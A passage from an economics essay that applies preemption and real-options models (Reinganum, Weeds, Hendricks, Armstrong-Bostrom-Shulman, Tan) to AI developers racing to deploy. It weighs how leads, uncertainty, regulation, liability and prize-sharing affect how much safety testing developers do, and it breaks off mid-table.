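The argument needs strong assumptions. Gilbert lists several, including that the firm that spends most is nearly certain to win, that a newcomer has no other way into the market, and that the newcomer can't sell its patent to the incumbent. Reinganum answered in 1983 with a model in which spending raises the chance of a discovery but doesn't guarantee it. If the discovery would make the old technology worthless, the incumbent spends less than the newcomer, because the new profit would partly replace profit the incumbent already earns. When the old technology would still be a close substitute, Gilbert finds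 plausible cases in which the incumbent spends more than twice as much as the newcomer.

The reason Reinganum gives for an incumbent to hold back weakens as its lead becomes less secure. If a rival is very likely to make the discovery soon, the incumbent will probably lose its old profit whatever it does, so it has as much to gain from the discovery as the newcomer. An AI company may be slow to replace a profitable model while its rivals are far behind, then become less reluctant as they catch up. It would then be keener to develop the next model, but that doesn't by itself justify releasing the model before it is safe.

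### Whether to use a lead before it goes

The case for early release is that a developer should use its lead while it has one. This argument can be right, depending on how the lead will end.

In the market-entry example, if the leader knows when the follower will enter, that date does not affect its own best entry date. A firm that is certain to be first does best to enter at 6.40 years, whether it expects the rival at 10.99 years or at eight. The earlier rival makes leading less profitable, but entering sooner would not recover any of the loss.

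The same is true of a prize that a developer can win by deploying at any time while it is ahead. If the developer knows that a rival will overtake it in exactly six months, it should keep testing for almost six months, because deploying earlier would not make it more likely to win the prize.

Not knowing when its lead will end does give a developer a reason to release sooner. In an invented example, first place is worth 100 to the developer if its system works and nothing if the system fails. Second place is worth 14. The probability of failure, $p$, starts at 0.3 and falls with testing at a continuous rate of 0.2 a month, so after $t$ months $p = 0.3e^{-0.2t}$. The developer doesn't know when a rival will overtake it, but the hazard rate of being overtaken is a constant $h$ per month. For simplicity, it loses nothing else by waiting.

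More testing raises the expected value of deploying at a monthly rate of $0.2 \times p \times 100$. But at the rate $h$, the developer loses first place, which is worth $100(1-p)$ on average, and gets 14 instead. It should stop testing when

$$0.2 \times p \times 100 = h\,\bigl(100(1-p) - 14\bigr).$$

| Monthly hazard of being overtaken | Value of second place | Time spent testing | Chance of failure at release |
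|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 14 | 6.7 months | 8 percent |
| 5 percent | 14 | 2.8 months | 17 percent |
| 10 percent | 14 | about a week | 29 percent |
| 5 percent | 50 | 5.5 months | 10 percent |

At a hazard of 10 percent a month, the lead lasts ten months on average, but the developer tests for only a week. If it knew the lead would last exactly ten months, it would test for nearly all that time and reduce the chance of failure to 4 percent. The average length of a lead is therefore a poor predictor of how much testing a developer will do.

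A constant hazard is probably too pessimistic for a developer that is well ahead, since a rival a year behind is unlikely to catch up next week. Suppose the hazard of being overtaken is zero for six months and 10 percent a month after that. In that case, the developer tests for the full six months and deploys with a 9 percent chance of failure. A large lead is useful because it gives the developer a period when waiting is nearly safe.

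The developer facing a 5 percent hazard also tests for almost twice as long when the value of second place rises from 14 to 50, because it loses less if it is overtaken. Developers have more time for testing in a market with room for several profitable companies than in one where the first takes nearly everything.

The hurry can be greater if the rival can choose when to move. Hsu and Lambrecht's *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information* studies an incumbent and a possible entrant competing for a patent of uncertain value. The entrant knows everything about the incumbent, but the incumbent doesn't know exactly what the investment would cost the entrant. Even a small probability of being preempted then gives the incumbent an incentive to invest so early that it gains nothing over letting the entrant win. In the invented example, a small hazard has only a small effect,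 probably because the rival there arrives at random, while Hsu and Lambrecht's entrant can anticipate the incumbent's plan and invest just before the incumbent does.

A lead can also shrink gradually. Suppose the developer is in no danger of being overtaken, but first place is worth 100 if it deploys today and 5 less for each month it waits. It then tests for only 1.7 months, even though it can foresee the whole decline. Some of this haste would exist without a rival, because a company with no competitors also loses a month's sales by waiting a month. The shrinking lead adds to the haste mainly if a bigger lead at release brings a lasting benefit, such as customers who stay after the rival arrives.

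Faster progress on the next model could be another lasting benefit, but a developer can often get that by using the current model internally. The argument for using a lead quickly may therefore support internal use more than deployment to customers.

### Racing ahead or spending the lead on safety

The public argument about AI leads is mostly about the United States and China. People who want the United States to go faster tend to say that coming first is decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also quote the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence.

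If the winner takes everything, second place in the invented example is worth nothing, and at a 5 percent hazard the developer tests for 2.0 months instead of 2.8. The case for speed is much stronger if second place is worse than nothing, for instance because a hostile winner would use its power against the loser. If second place is worth minus 50, the developer should deploy at once, despite a 30 percent chance of failure. People who agree on the technical risk can therefore disagree completely about testing, because they disagree about how bad it would be to come second.

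These statements are arguments for getting to powerful AI first. They don't depend on the lead being about to disappear, so a country with a secure lead could accept them and still take its time. Justifying the deployment of an unfinished system also requires claiming that waiting is likely to lose first place and that deploying early would secure it.

Anthropic also wants to stay ahead, but it emphasizes stopping the lead from shrinking. In an essay on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, the company argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because those who lead can shape the rules. It says American export controls have helped preserve a large advantage in computing power, and that the present task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". In the invented example, measures that slow the rival reduce the hazard. A fall from 5 percent to 2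 percent increases testing time from 2.8 months to 6.7, if the developer chooses to spend the extra time on testing.

Others want to protect the lead in order to have that time. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favors extending the American lead over China to gain more time to manage risks and to strengthen the American position in international negotiations. On this view, a lead has served its purpose if the developer uses it up on safety work and finishes only slightly ahead, whereas someone who values the lead for its own sake would regard most of it as wasted.

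In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario that compares several ways to use a lead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, Plan B would sabotage Chinese AI development and use the resulting lead for safety, Plan C would rely on the leading companies to slow down voluntarily, and Plan D would race to superintelligence at full speed. Timewell's *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario, calls Plan C "Burn the Lead", meaning that the leading lab uses part of its lead for safety.

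The group recommends none of these. *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, the American government seeks an agreement because of the objection that China would continue its own research if the United States slowed down alone. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes this objection in *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

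That objection is sound once the lead has run out, but a country can still use its lead to pause before then. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be ahead, even if its rival continues at full speed. But it can't wait alone for much longer than its lead lasts, and the ten-year delay in Plan A is far longer than any lead its supporters are counting on.

Rendall and colleagues object to racing on other grounds. A race, they argue, could make each side fear that the balance of power was shifting, and states have historically gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They have some doubts that this would happen with AI, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They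 also think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so an American rush to beat it could prompt it to start racing.

The invented example treats the hazard as fixed, but if deploying early alarms the rival and makes it speed up, the developer may gain less than the formula suggests. Sabotage under Plan B could also provoke the rival, so a lead gained that way might be shorter than its planners expected. Some of the people Rendall and colleagues cite also believe spying could make any advantage brief. A brief advantage would weaken both the case for using a lead as a buffer and the case for racing to get one.

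Their main worry is that people could lose control of a superintelligent system, which is much worse than a product failing. If the developer loses another 100 when its own system fails, but not when a rival's does, the time it spends testing at a 5 percent hazard rises from 2.8 months to 6.2. Someone who expects that much damage from a failure will therefore want to spend far more of the lead on safety than someone who expects only a lost sale.

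For a company, the relevant lead is over its nearest competitor, which may be another American company. Both sides often speak of "the lead" as though the United States were a single developer. The Center for AI Safety describes OpenAI as racing intensely with Anthropic. If an American company is a year ahead of China but a month ahead of its nearest American competitor, it can spend only about a month on safety before that competitor catches up, unless the competitor slows down too.

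## Conditions that weaken or reverse the rush

The two firms in the market-entry example know exactly what the market is worth, see each other's moves at once, and sell a product that never improves. Real firms rarely meet all three conditions. Changing any one affects how much a firm gains by going first, and some changes make both firms want to go second.

### When nobody knows what the technology is worth

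Suppose a technology costs $100 million to adopt and the decision is irreversible. In a year it will turn out to be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with equal probability. A firm that adopts today makes $20 million on average. A firm that waits can learn the value first and adopt only if it is $180 million. It then has an even chance of making $80 million, which averages $40 million, ignoring interest. The extra $20 million is the option value of waiting, and it comes from avoiding the loss in the bad case.

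A rival can take this option away. If the rival has a probability $q$ of capturing the whole market during the year, waiting is worth only $40(1-q)$ million dollars, so the firm should adopt at once if $q$ is above one-half.

In practice, the rival also chooses when to move. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that can each start a research project to win the same patent. Once a firm starts, it makes the discovery at a constant hazard rate. The first firm to discover wins the patent, and the other gets nothing. The patent's value rises and falls randomly, so each firm waits until it is high enough to justify the cost of the project.

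Suppose a project costs $100 million, the interest rate is 5 percent, each active firm's hazard rate of discovery is 5 percent a year, and the patent's value has no trend. Weeds's formulas then give the following patent values at which firms start.

| | Patent value varies by about 20 percent a year | Patent value varies by about 60 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| A single firm with no rival starts | $373 million | $1,083 million |
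| A common owner of both firms starts the first project | $378 million | $1,270 million |
| Under preemption, the leader starts | $243 million | $507 million |
| Under preemption, the follower starts | $467 million | $1,055 million |
| Both firms wait and start together | not stable | $1,625 million |

At the lower volatility, fear of the rival makes the leader start when the patent is worth about two-thirds of the value at which a firm without a rival would start. At the higher volatility, both firms can wait, and if they do, they start even later than a common owner would start its first project. In this example, joint waiting becomes stable when volatility exceeds about 40 percent a year.

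The firms can wait because each knows that starting would prompt its rival to respond. Once one firm starts, the other could lose its option at any time, so it has less reason to hold back. A potential leader expects this and sees little benefit in going first. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end.

Preemption is still possible at the higher volatility, but it is worse for both firms. With the patent worth $300 million today, each firm's position is worth about $56 million if both wait and $47 million if they expect preemption. Weeds regards preemption here as somewhat irrational, but it may seem rational to a firm that doubts its rival will wait.

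Joint waiting is less likely when the hazard rate of discovery is higher, because a head start is then more likely to decide the race. If discovery is almost immediate, the leader starts as soon as the patent is worth the project's $100 million cost, and the option value of waiting disappears.

In Mason and Weeds's model, a little uncertainty can make the leader adopt earlier rather than later if network effects are strong, meaning that each adopter benefits a lot when the other adopts too. They attribute this to the contest for the lead, which makes the leader move when leading and following are equally good, rather than at the time that would be best for it.

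AI developers would hold back for these reasons only if the uncertainty cleared up while they waited, a short head start did not decide the contest, and their decision was hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that outsiders have downloaded.

### Learning from whoever goes first

In Weeds's model, firms learn the patent's value just by watching the market. In Hoppe's own model, which she describes in her survey, the technology is good with probability $p$ and otherwise adds nothing to profits, and firms learn which only when one of them adopts it. The follower therefore never pays for a bad technology.

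Suppose each firm in the market-entry example already earns $0.8 million a year from an older product. If the new market is good, a firm alone in it earns $10.8 million a year in total, and its rival's old product earns nothing. Once both have entered, each earns $4 million a year in total. If the market is bad, entering leaves annual profits unchanged and wastes the entry cost.

Both firms are better off with a slightly worse technology, one whose market is good with a probability of 64 percent rather than 65 percent. At 65 percent, the first firm enters after 7.5 years, and each firm expects to gain $3.32 million in today's money. At 64 percent, the first firm enters after 8.6 years and expects to gain $3.48 million, while the follower expects to gain $3.53 million.

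At 65 percent, going first at the leader's best date still pays slightly more than following, so each firm tries to enter before the other, and the first entry comes about a year earlier. This hurts the follower too, because the leader takes the follower's old business for longer. At 64 percent, each firm would rather follow, so the leader can choose its date without fear of preemption. Without the old product, the game would change from preemption to waiting at about 68 percent, and neither firm's payoff would change abruptly at that point.

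In a second model, Hoppe lets firms improve their chances through their own research as well as by watching a rival. A firm with a rival may then wait for better odds than a monopolist would, even if going first brings a large advantage. Each competing firm would earn less from the technology than a monopolist, so it loses less by waiting.

The same two firms can also switch between racing and waiting. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023), the follower has a lower entry cost. The firms compete to enter first at some levels of demand, and each waits to be the follower at others. In *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015), firms can switch markets, and a single game can include both racing and waiting.

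An AI developer could learn from a rival's release whether customers want a product, or how it fails. That would slow the rush only if the failure were visible, the follower could fix its own system in time, and customers were still available when it did. The company considering releasing first would also have to be unsure whether its system will work, because a company that is confident, rightly or wrongly, has little to gain from letting someone else test the market.

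### A product that keeps improving

A follower may also do better because it has had longer to develop its product. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can each enter a market once, with the quality available at the time. Quality rises steadily. The leader earns monopoly profits until the follower enters with a better product.

If leading becomes more profitable than following before the leader's best entry date, the firms race as usual and lose the gains from waiting. If following is still more profitable at that date, one firm enters then and the other keeps developing. Dutta and colleagues call this second outcome a maturation equilibrium. Neither firm hurries, and the follower earns more over its lifetime.

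They illustrate this with customers who differ in how much they care about quality. The more customers differ, the less the two products compete on price, and the more room there is for a later, better one. With their formulas, maturation occurs only if the customers who care most about quality value it about 30 times as much as those who care least.

That example assumes that everyone buys one of the two products, even though customers differ so much that everyone who bought the leader's product would be paying more than it was worth to them. Hoppe reports that in a version she studied with Lehmann-Grube, where customers can refuse to buy, the firms always race if quality improves at no cost. The general argument for maturation still holds, but only in a market where following is more profitable than it is here.

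High development costs can make following more profitable than leading. In Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube's model, each firm pays for development until it enters the market, at a rate that rises as the product improves. They found numerically that the firms race when costs are below a certain level, and that each prefers to follow when costs are above it. Although the follower pays for development for longer than the leader, high costs probably make it stop developing and enter sooner than it otherwise would, which leaves the leader less time alone in the market.

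An established firm may enter before a newcomer. Dutta and colleagues point out that if the established firm were to lead, it would choose a later date than a newcomer would, because its new product would take sales from its old one. The newcomer can therefore let its own best date for leading pass, which shows that it intends to follow, and leave the established firm to go first.

Rapid improvement and high development costs can favor the second mover when firms can enter only once. AI models improve quickly and cost a great deal to develop, but a company that releases an early model can release a better one a few months later, and the follower then has to compete with the newer model. In Riordan and Salant's *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (1994), firms can adopt repeatedly as a technology improves. If they compete on price, one firm makes every adoption, and the race to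 stay ahead uses up all its profit. This result need not hold if they compete on quantity. Waiting for a better model is therefore more attractive when an early release ties a company to a design it can't easily replace.

### Rivals that can't see each other's progress

Hendricks drops the earlier assumption that each firm knows its rival can go first. In his model, a firm is either an innovator, which can lead or follow, or an imitator, which can only follow. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's.

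An innovator can then gain by holding back. If it passes up an early chance to adopt, its rival becomes more confident of facing an imitator and sees less need to hurry. So both innovators wait at first. Later, either may adopt at any moment, and each is certain to adopt by the leader's best date if its rival has not.

Hendricks gives a simple formula for the length of the quiet period when payoffs rise in straight lines. Let $a$ be the rate at which the payoff from leading rises over time, $b$ the rate at which the payoff from following rises, and $q$ the probability that the rival is an imitator. The quiet period then covers a fraction

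$$q^{(a-b)/a}$$

of the time between the preemption date and the leader's best date. If $q$ is 10 percent and the payoff from following rises three-quarters as fast as the payoff from leading, the firms hold back for 56 percent of that time. If the payoff from following doesn't rise at all, they hold back for only 10 percent of it.

Small doubts can therefore have a large effect, but they don't always. In the market-entry example, where the payoff from following is constant, a 10 percent chance that the rival is an imitator delays the earliest possible entry only from 3.58 years to 3.70, and raises an innovator's expected payoff from $8.9 million to $9.5 million. A 50 percent chance delays it to 4.3 years and raises the payoff to $12.0 million.

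AI companies would need serious doubts about whether their rivals could or would go first. The leading companies have all released advanced models before, so they probably have little doubt about each other's ability. They may be less sure whether a rival is willing to release a system it considers unsafe.

A firm may also know that its rival is capable but not how far the rival has got. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that secretly improve their inventions. Improvements arrive at random, and either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. In the equilibria the paper studies, each firm patents once its invention is worth more than a threshold, which falls over time.

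Suppose improvements arrive about once a year and are worth $10 million on average. Their sizes follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are more common than large ones. The interest rate is 10 percent, research costs nothing extra, and the loser gets nothing. A firm with no rival would patent once its invention was worth $100 million. With a secret rival, the threshold starts almost as high, because the rival probably has nothing yet. Over time, the rival becomes more likely to be one improvement away from patenting, and the threshold falls towards $9 million.

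If the firms could see each other's progress, they would patent by the time their two inventions were worth about $18 million combined. Each would know when the other was about to act, so they would undercut each other as in the basic model. Secrecy weakens this undercutting, and Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that leaks and industrial espionage make firms disclose their inventions earlier. If the winner's invention doesn't affect the loser's payoff, secrecy also brings the firms closer to the date that is best for them jointly.

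Secrecy tends to slow a rush when rivals are ready to act and to hasten it when they are not. In the market-entry example, a firm that knew its rival was an imitator would wait 6.40 years to enter, but a firm that thought there was only a 50 percent chance of this might enter after as little as 4.3 years. Hsu and Lambrecht's incumbent likewise invests too early because it can't tell how much investing would cost the entrant.

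A researcher with a new idea doesn't know whether anyone else has had it. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who make breakthroughs in private, then decide how long to develop them before publishing. Waiting improves the work but risks someone else publishing first. Becoming better at finding ideas and becoming better at developing them have contrasting effects.

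Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when researchers differ in ability, those who discover ideas faster also let them mature for longer. This is probably because a fast researcher's competitors are slower, which makes waiting less risky. By the same reasoning, an AI company that reaches each new capability well before its rivals would have less reason to cut testing short, but only if it knew that it was usually first.

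### A third firm close behind

In the market-entry example, adding a third firm delays the first entry because the leader would have less time alone in the market. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that this effect can be strong enough to eliminate the race to enter first, so that two or more firms enter at the same moment. They call this clustering.

To see when this happens, suppose a firm alone in the market earns $6 million a year instead of $10 million. Each firm still earns $4 million when there are two and $2 million when there are three. A firm sure of being first would enter after 9.0 years.

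With only two firms, the threat of preemption brings the first entry forward to 7.4 years. With three, the contest to avoid being last makes the second firm enter at 8.6 years. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to enter even earlier and pay a higher price, and earning $6 million instead of $4 million doesn't justify that. Two firms therefore enter together at 8.6 years, and the third follows at 14.5. The leaders enter only 0.4 years before their preferred date, compared with 1.6 years with two firms.

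The first two entries cluster as long as a lone firm would earn less than about $6.4 million a year. Above that, one firm gains enough from being alone to enter before the others. In general, firms cluster when profits at successive positions are close enough together. An economist who observes a cluster and has reason to think preemption caused it can therefore put an upper limit on how much profit the early firms lost to each other.

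Several studies of how technologies spread have found that firms adopt faster once a rival has adopted. Researchers have usually attributed this to firms learning from each other or benefiting from each other's adoption. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler offer another explanation, since preemption alone can produce the same pattern.

Clustering among AI developers would require at least three at a similar level. Sharing first place would have to be nearly as good as holding it alone, and third place would have to be much worse. If the first company to reach some capability could keep most of the market, developers would again race to be first. A third developer weakens the rush only while the others expect it to wait for its own best date, so one willing to release whatever the consequences would remove that effect.

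Several companies releasing similar models within weeks of each other could therefore mean that none of them thought it worth giving up much to be first, or that they were all rushing. To tell which from the release dates, one would also need to know when each company would have released without rivals.

### Rules on prices and entry

A government can weaken the rush by making it less profitable to adopt first. Riordan (1992), in *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption*, found that price and entry controls often slow adoption in this way, and that the delay is often beneficial. He applied the argument to cable and telephone companies deciding when to install fiber-optic networks.

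In the original market-entry example, suppose a price cap cuts a lone seller's profit from $10 million a year to $7 million but has no effect once both firms are selling. The first firm then enters at 6.2 years instead of 3.6. Each firm still makes $8.9 million from the market, because without the cap the leader would have spent the extra profit on entering early.

Such a cap can also slow adoption too much. In this example, the best entry date for society without a cap was 4.4 years if buyers gained $5 million a year from the first entry. A cap that delays entry to 6.2 years makes those buyers wait almost two years too long, although they pay less afterwards. For a dangerous product, where harm to outsiders is the main concern, the extra delay might be worthwhile.

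Riordan also found that regulation can change which firm goes first, speeding up one firm's adoption while slowing the other's. Similarly, an AI rule that binds only some developers may let a developer outside its reach go first. To slow the rush, regulators would need to reduce the reward for being first for every developer that could plausibly take the lead. They could cap what the first company may charge, or bar anyone from deploying before a common date. A rule that makes AI less profitable for all developers, regardless of when they deploy, would do less to reduce the advantage of going first.

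### Trying the technology before committing to it

All these models make a firm choose between adopting and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by Tewari (2026) of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, adds the option of a small trial. It covers businesses that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. Such a business can install an AI system fully, run a pilot, or wait a year and see how much the technology has improved.

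Full deployment earns money at once, but a system built around today's models may benefit only partly from next year's progress. A business that runs a pilot earns nothing directly from it, but learns how to use AI well and can still decide against full deployment.

Suppose installing a system costs $15 million and would bring in $10 million this year. Next year's models are equally likely to be no better than today's or three times as valuable. A system installed now would capture 30 percent of any improvement. A pilot costs $1 million and makes later use 20 percent more productive. In the table's faster case, next year's models are either 1.5 or 3.5 times as valuable as today's.

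| Choice now | Expected gain, slower progress ($ million) | Expected gain, faster progress ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Run a pilot | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| Wait | 7.5 | 10.0 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but it helps full deployment least, and simply waiting is now better than deploying. The result also depends on how easily the business can upgrade. With slower progress, full deployment is best if the installed system would capture more than 45 percent of the improvement. The pilot is worthwhile only if it costs less than the value of what the business learns from it, which is $3 million in this example.

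Tewari deliberately leaves out competition. If a rival might take the whole business during the year from a firm that hasn't fully deployed, the pilot in this example is better than full deployment only when the probability of that loss is below 14 percent. With faster progress, the threshold rises to 30 percent. The option to run a pilot therefore weakens the rush but doesn't remove it.

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a pilot is a trial with a small group of customers, or use inside the company. This could replace an early release only if the developer could learn most of what it needs to know about the system's faults, with much less danger than in a full release. Internal use may not be much safer if the main risk is that the company loses control of the system. If a limited trial were enough to win early customers, the developer could keep much of the advantage of going first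 while it finished testing.

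## Why a disaster that would hit everyone may not slow an AI deployment race

The firms in the market-entry example risk only their own money, but an AI developer that deploys a dangerous system also endangers its rival and everyone else. Whether the risk of a severe disaster leads both developers to hold back depends on what each expects to happen if it waits.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal model of AI developers trading safety for speed. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $m$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The system works with probability $s$, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at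 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

$$s = \frac{m}{en},$$

or full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, $m = 0.5$ and $e = 1$, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent.

In this model, a worse disaster does make the teams more careful. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If a disaster is also worth 0, losing is as bad as a disaster, so $e = 1$. If a disaster is worth minus 100, losing is half as bad as a disaster when both are compared with winning, so $e$ falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. At minus 300, both teams take full precautions, because a team that cuts safety might have won anyway and would then have added risk for nothing.

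When the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by $e$. With $e = 1$, shrinking the lead from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 80 percent, even though the same team still wins.

### How the disaster drops out

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players, roughly the United States and China, can each pay $I$ to deploy artificial general intelligence. A working system is worth $V$, which changes over time according to

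$$dV_t = \mu V_t\,dt + \sigma V_t\,dZ_t .$$

The first term is steady growth at rate $\mu$, and the second adds random shocks whose size depends on $\sigma$. Tan's main results don't depend on this process, because they come from comparing payoffs only at the moment of deployment.

Let $q$ be the probability that the system is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the follower gets a share $S$ of its value and the leader gets the rest. Tan takes $S$ to be close to zero, on the view that the winner would dominate the loser militarily and economically. If the system is unsafe, each player loses $D$. The payoffs are

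$$L = (1-S)qV - (1-q)D - I, \qquad F = SqV - (1-q)D .$$

As in the basic model, preemption drives the leader's payoff down to the follower's. The expected disaster cost, $(1-q)D$, is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out when $L = F$. Leading becomes better than following once $V$ exceeds

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)q} .$$

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, and second place is worth nothing. Each player would then rather lead than follow if the system is worth more than $12.5 billion, however bad the disaster would be.

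Deployment is worthwhile for the leader in its own right only when $L$ is above zero, which requires $V$ to exceed

$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-q)D}{(1-S)q} .$$

If a disaster would cost each player $100 billion, this threshold is $37.5 billion. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". At a value of $30 billion, for example, the leader expects to lose $6 billion and the follower $20 billion. A player that is sure its rival is about to deploy will therefore deploy first.

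| Disaster cost to each player ($ billion) | Leading beats following above ($ billion) | Deploying pays for the leader above ($ billion) | Deploying pays for both players jointly above ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 300 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 162.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

The region widens as $D$ grows because $V_S$ rises while $V_P$ doesn't change. The players deploy at the same point however bad the disaster would be, but when it would be worse, more of those deployments have a negative expected value.

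The region exists whenever the expected disaster cost is above a certain level. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the condition as

$$(1-q)D > \frac{IS}{1-2S} .$$

If second place is worth nothing, the region exists whenever there is any risk. Even if the follower gets 10 percent of the value, the region disappears only when the system in the example is at least 98.75 percent likely to be safe.

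The table's last column is Tan's social planner's threshold,

$$\frac{I + 2(1-q)D}{q},$$

in which the disaster counts twice. A player that ignored its rival and deployed whenever its own expected gain was positive would still deploy too early by this standard. The planner counts only the two players, so the benchmark is what is best for them jointly. Counting harm to the rest of the world would raise it further.

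### Why both players don't simply wait

Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, describes Washington and Beijing as knowing the technology is unsafe but fearing even more that the other will get it first.

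But a nuclear war would also devastate both sides. The cases differ because Tan assumes that when one side waits, nobody attacks in the nuclear case but the rival deploys in the AI case.

At a value of $30 billion, both players would do better if neither ever deployed. Whether they can both hold off depends on how high they expect the value to rise. If it will eventually pass $37.5 billion, each expects the other to deploy then and would rather deploy slightly earlier than come second. As in the basic model, this undercutting moves deployment back to the point where the value is $12.5 billion. If the value will never exceed $30 billion, a player has no reason to deploy while its rival is waiting. Both can then wait indefinitely, although a rush to deploy is also stable.

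The size of the disaster doesn't matter when a player compares leading with following, but it does when the player compares deploying with nobody deploying. If a disaster would cost $1,000 billion, the system would have to be worth more than $262.5 billion before either player wanted to deploy against a patient rival. If nobody expects the system to become that valuable, restraint can last. Progress in safety can weaken this restraint, because it lowers the threshold and gives each player more reason to expect the other to deploy eventually.

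### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan proposes two main remedies. The first is a private liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system. Only the leader faces it, so it doesn't cancel out. When second place is worth nothing, a liability of $2D$, or $200 billion in the example, raises the preemption threshold to the planner's. A liability of $100 billion would raise the threshold to $37.5 billion, the point at which deployment would have been worthwhile for the leader without the liability.

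Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and expects liability to work best for disasters that institutions would survive. Since nobody could collect after the worst disasters, the developer would have to post the money in advance. It would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

Such a scheme could need much less money than Tan's formula suggests. In the formula, the leader pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20 percent chance in the example. For a player that cares only about expected value, forfeiting $40 billion for certain is as strong a deterrent as a 20 percent chance of losing $200 billion.

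The second remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute part of the profits from AI. The preemption threshold reaches the planner's when the follower's share is

$$S^* = \frac{(1-q)D}{I + 2(1-q)D} .$$

This share is 40 percent in the example, and 49 percent if the disaster would cost each player $1,000 billion. Both players break even at the point of deployment with a 40 percent share, but each still expects to lose $20 billion with the $200 billion liability, because the liability payment goes to someone else.

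Gan's scenario gives a rough comparison of the two approaches. Three racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, partly because each counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. If each counted all of that danger, as well-designed liability rules might make it do, the chance would fall to 33 percent. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, as with an equal split, the chance would fall to 12 percent. A shared limit on research, set in the labs' joint interest, would bring it to 6 percent. The advantage of removing the contest is smaller when the technology is less dangerous. The figures also depend on Gan's assumption that racing labs would put half their computing power into research.

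Tan thinks prize-sharing is most necessary when the winning country would gain lasting dominance over its rival, but it is also hardest to enforce then, because the winner could refuse to hand over a 40 percent share. Kapelko objects more generally that Tan's remedies need an authority with power over the players, and no world government exists. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would help labs share computing power and data, and spend its fees on safety research. If that research also made AI more capable, the broker could speed up the race.

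### When the risk does not cancel

The cancellation requires the disaster to be about equally likely whoever deploys, and whenever they do it. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a player's own system is safe if it deploys now, and $q_2$ the chance that the rival's system is safe if the player lets it go first. With nothing for second place, the advantage of leading is

$$L - F = q_1V - I + (q_1 - q_2)D .$$

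Tan applies this formula to a player that believes it is safer than its rival. If the player thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's is 75 percent likely, a disaster cost of $100 billion lowers the minimum value at which it should deploy from $12.5 billion to $6.25 billion. If it puts the rival's chance at 70 percent, it should deploy at any value. In this case, a worse disaster speeds up the race, and the players most worried about it may hurry most. Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified moving fast by claiming to be safer than their rivals.

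The formula also gives a reason to slow down. If the rival would deploy later, after testing had made its system 90 percent likely to be safe, the threshold for going first rises to $25 billion, or to $137.5 billion if the disaster would cost $1,000 billion.

A simple example shows how this affects the race. Two developers each choose whether to deploy now, with a 30 percent risk of disaster, or to test first, which cuts the risk to 10 percent. Success is worth 100 to the first to deploy and nothing to the other. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. Only the first system deployed can cause a disaster, and if it does, each developer loses $D$. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

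| | Rival deploys now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | $35 - 0.3D$ | $70 - 0.3D$ |
| Test first | $-0.3D$ | $45 - 0.1D$ |

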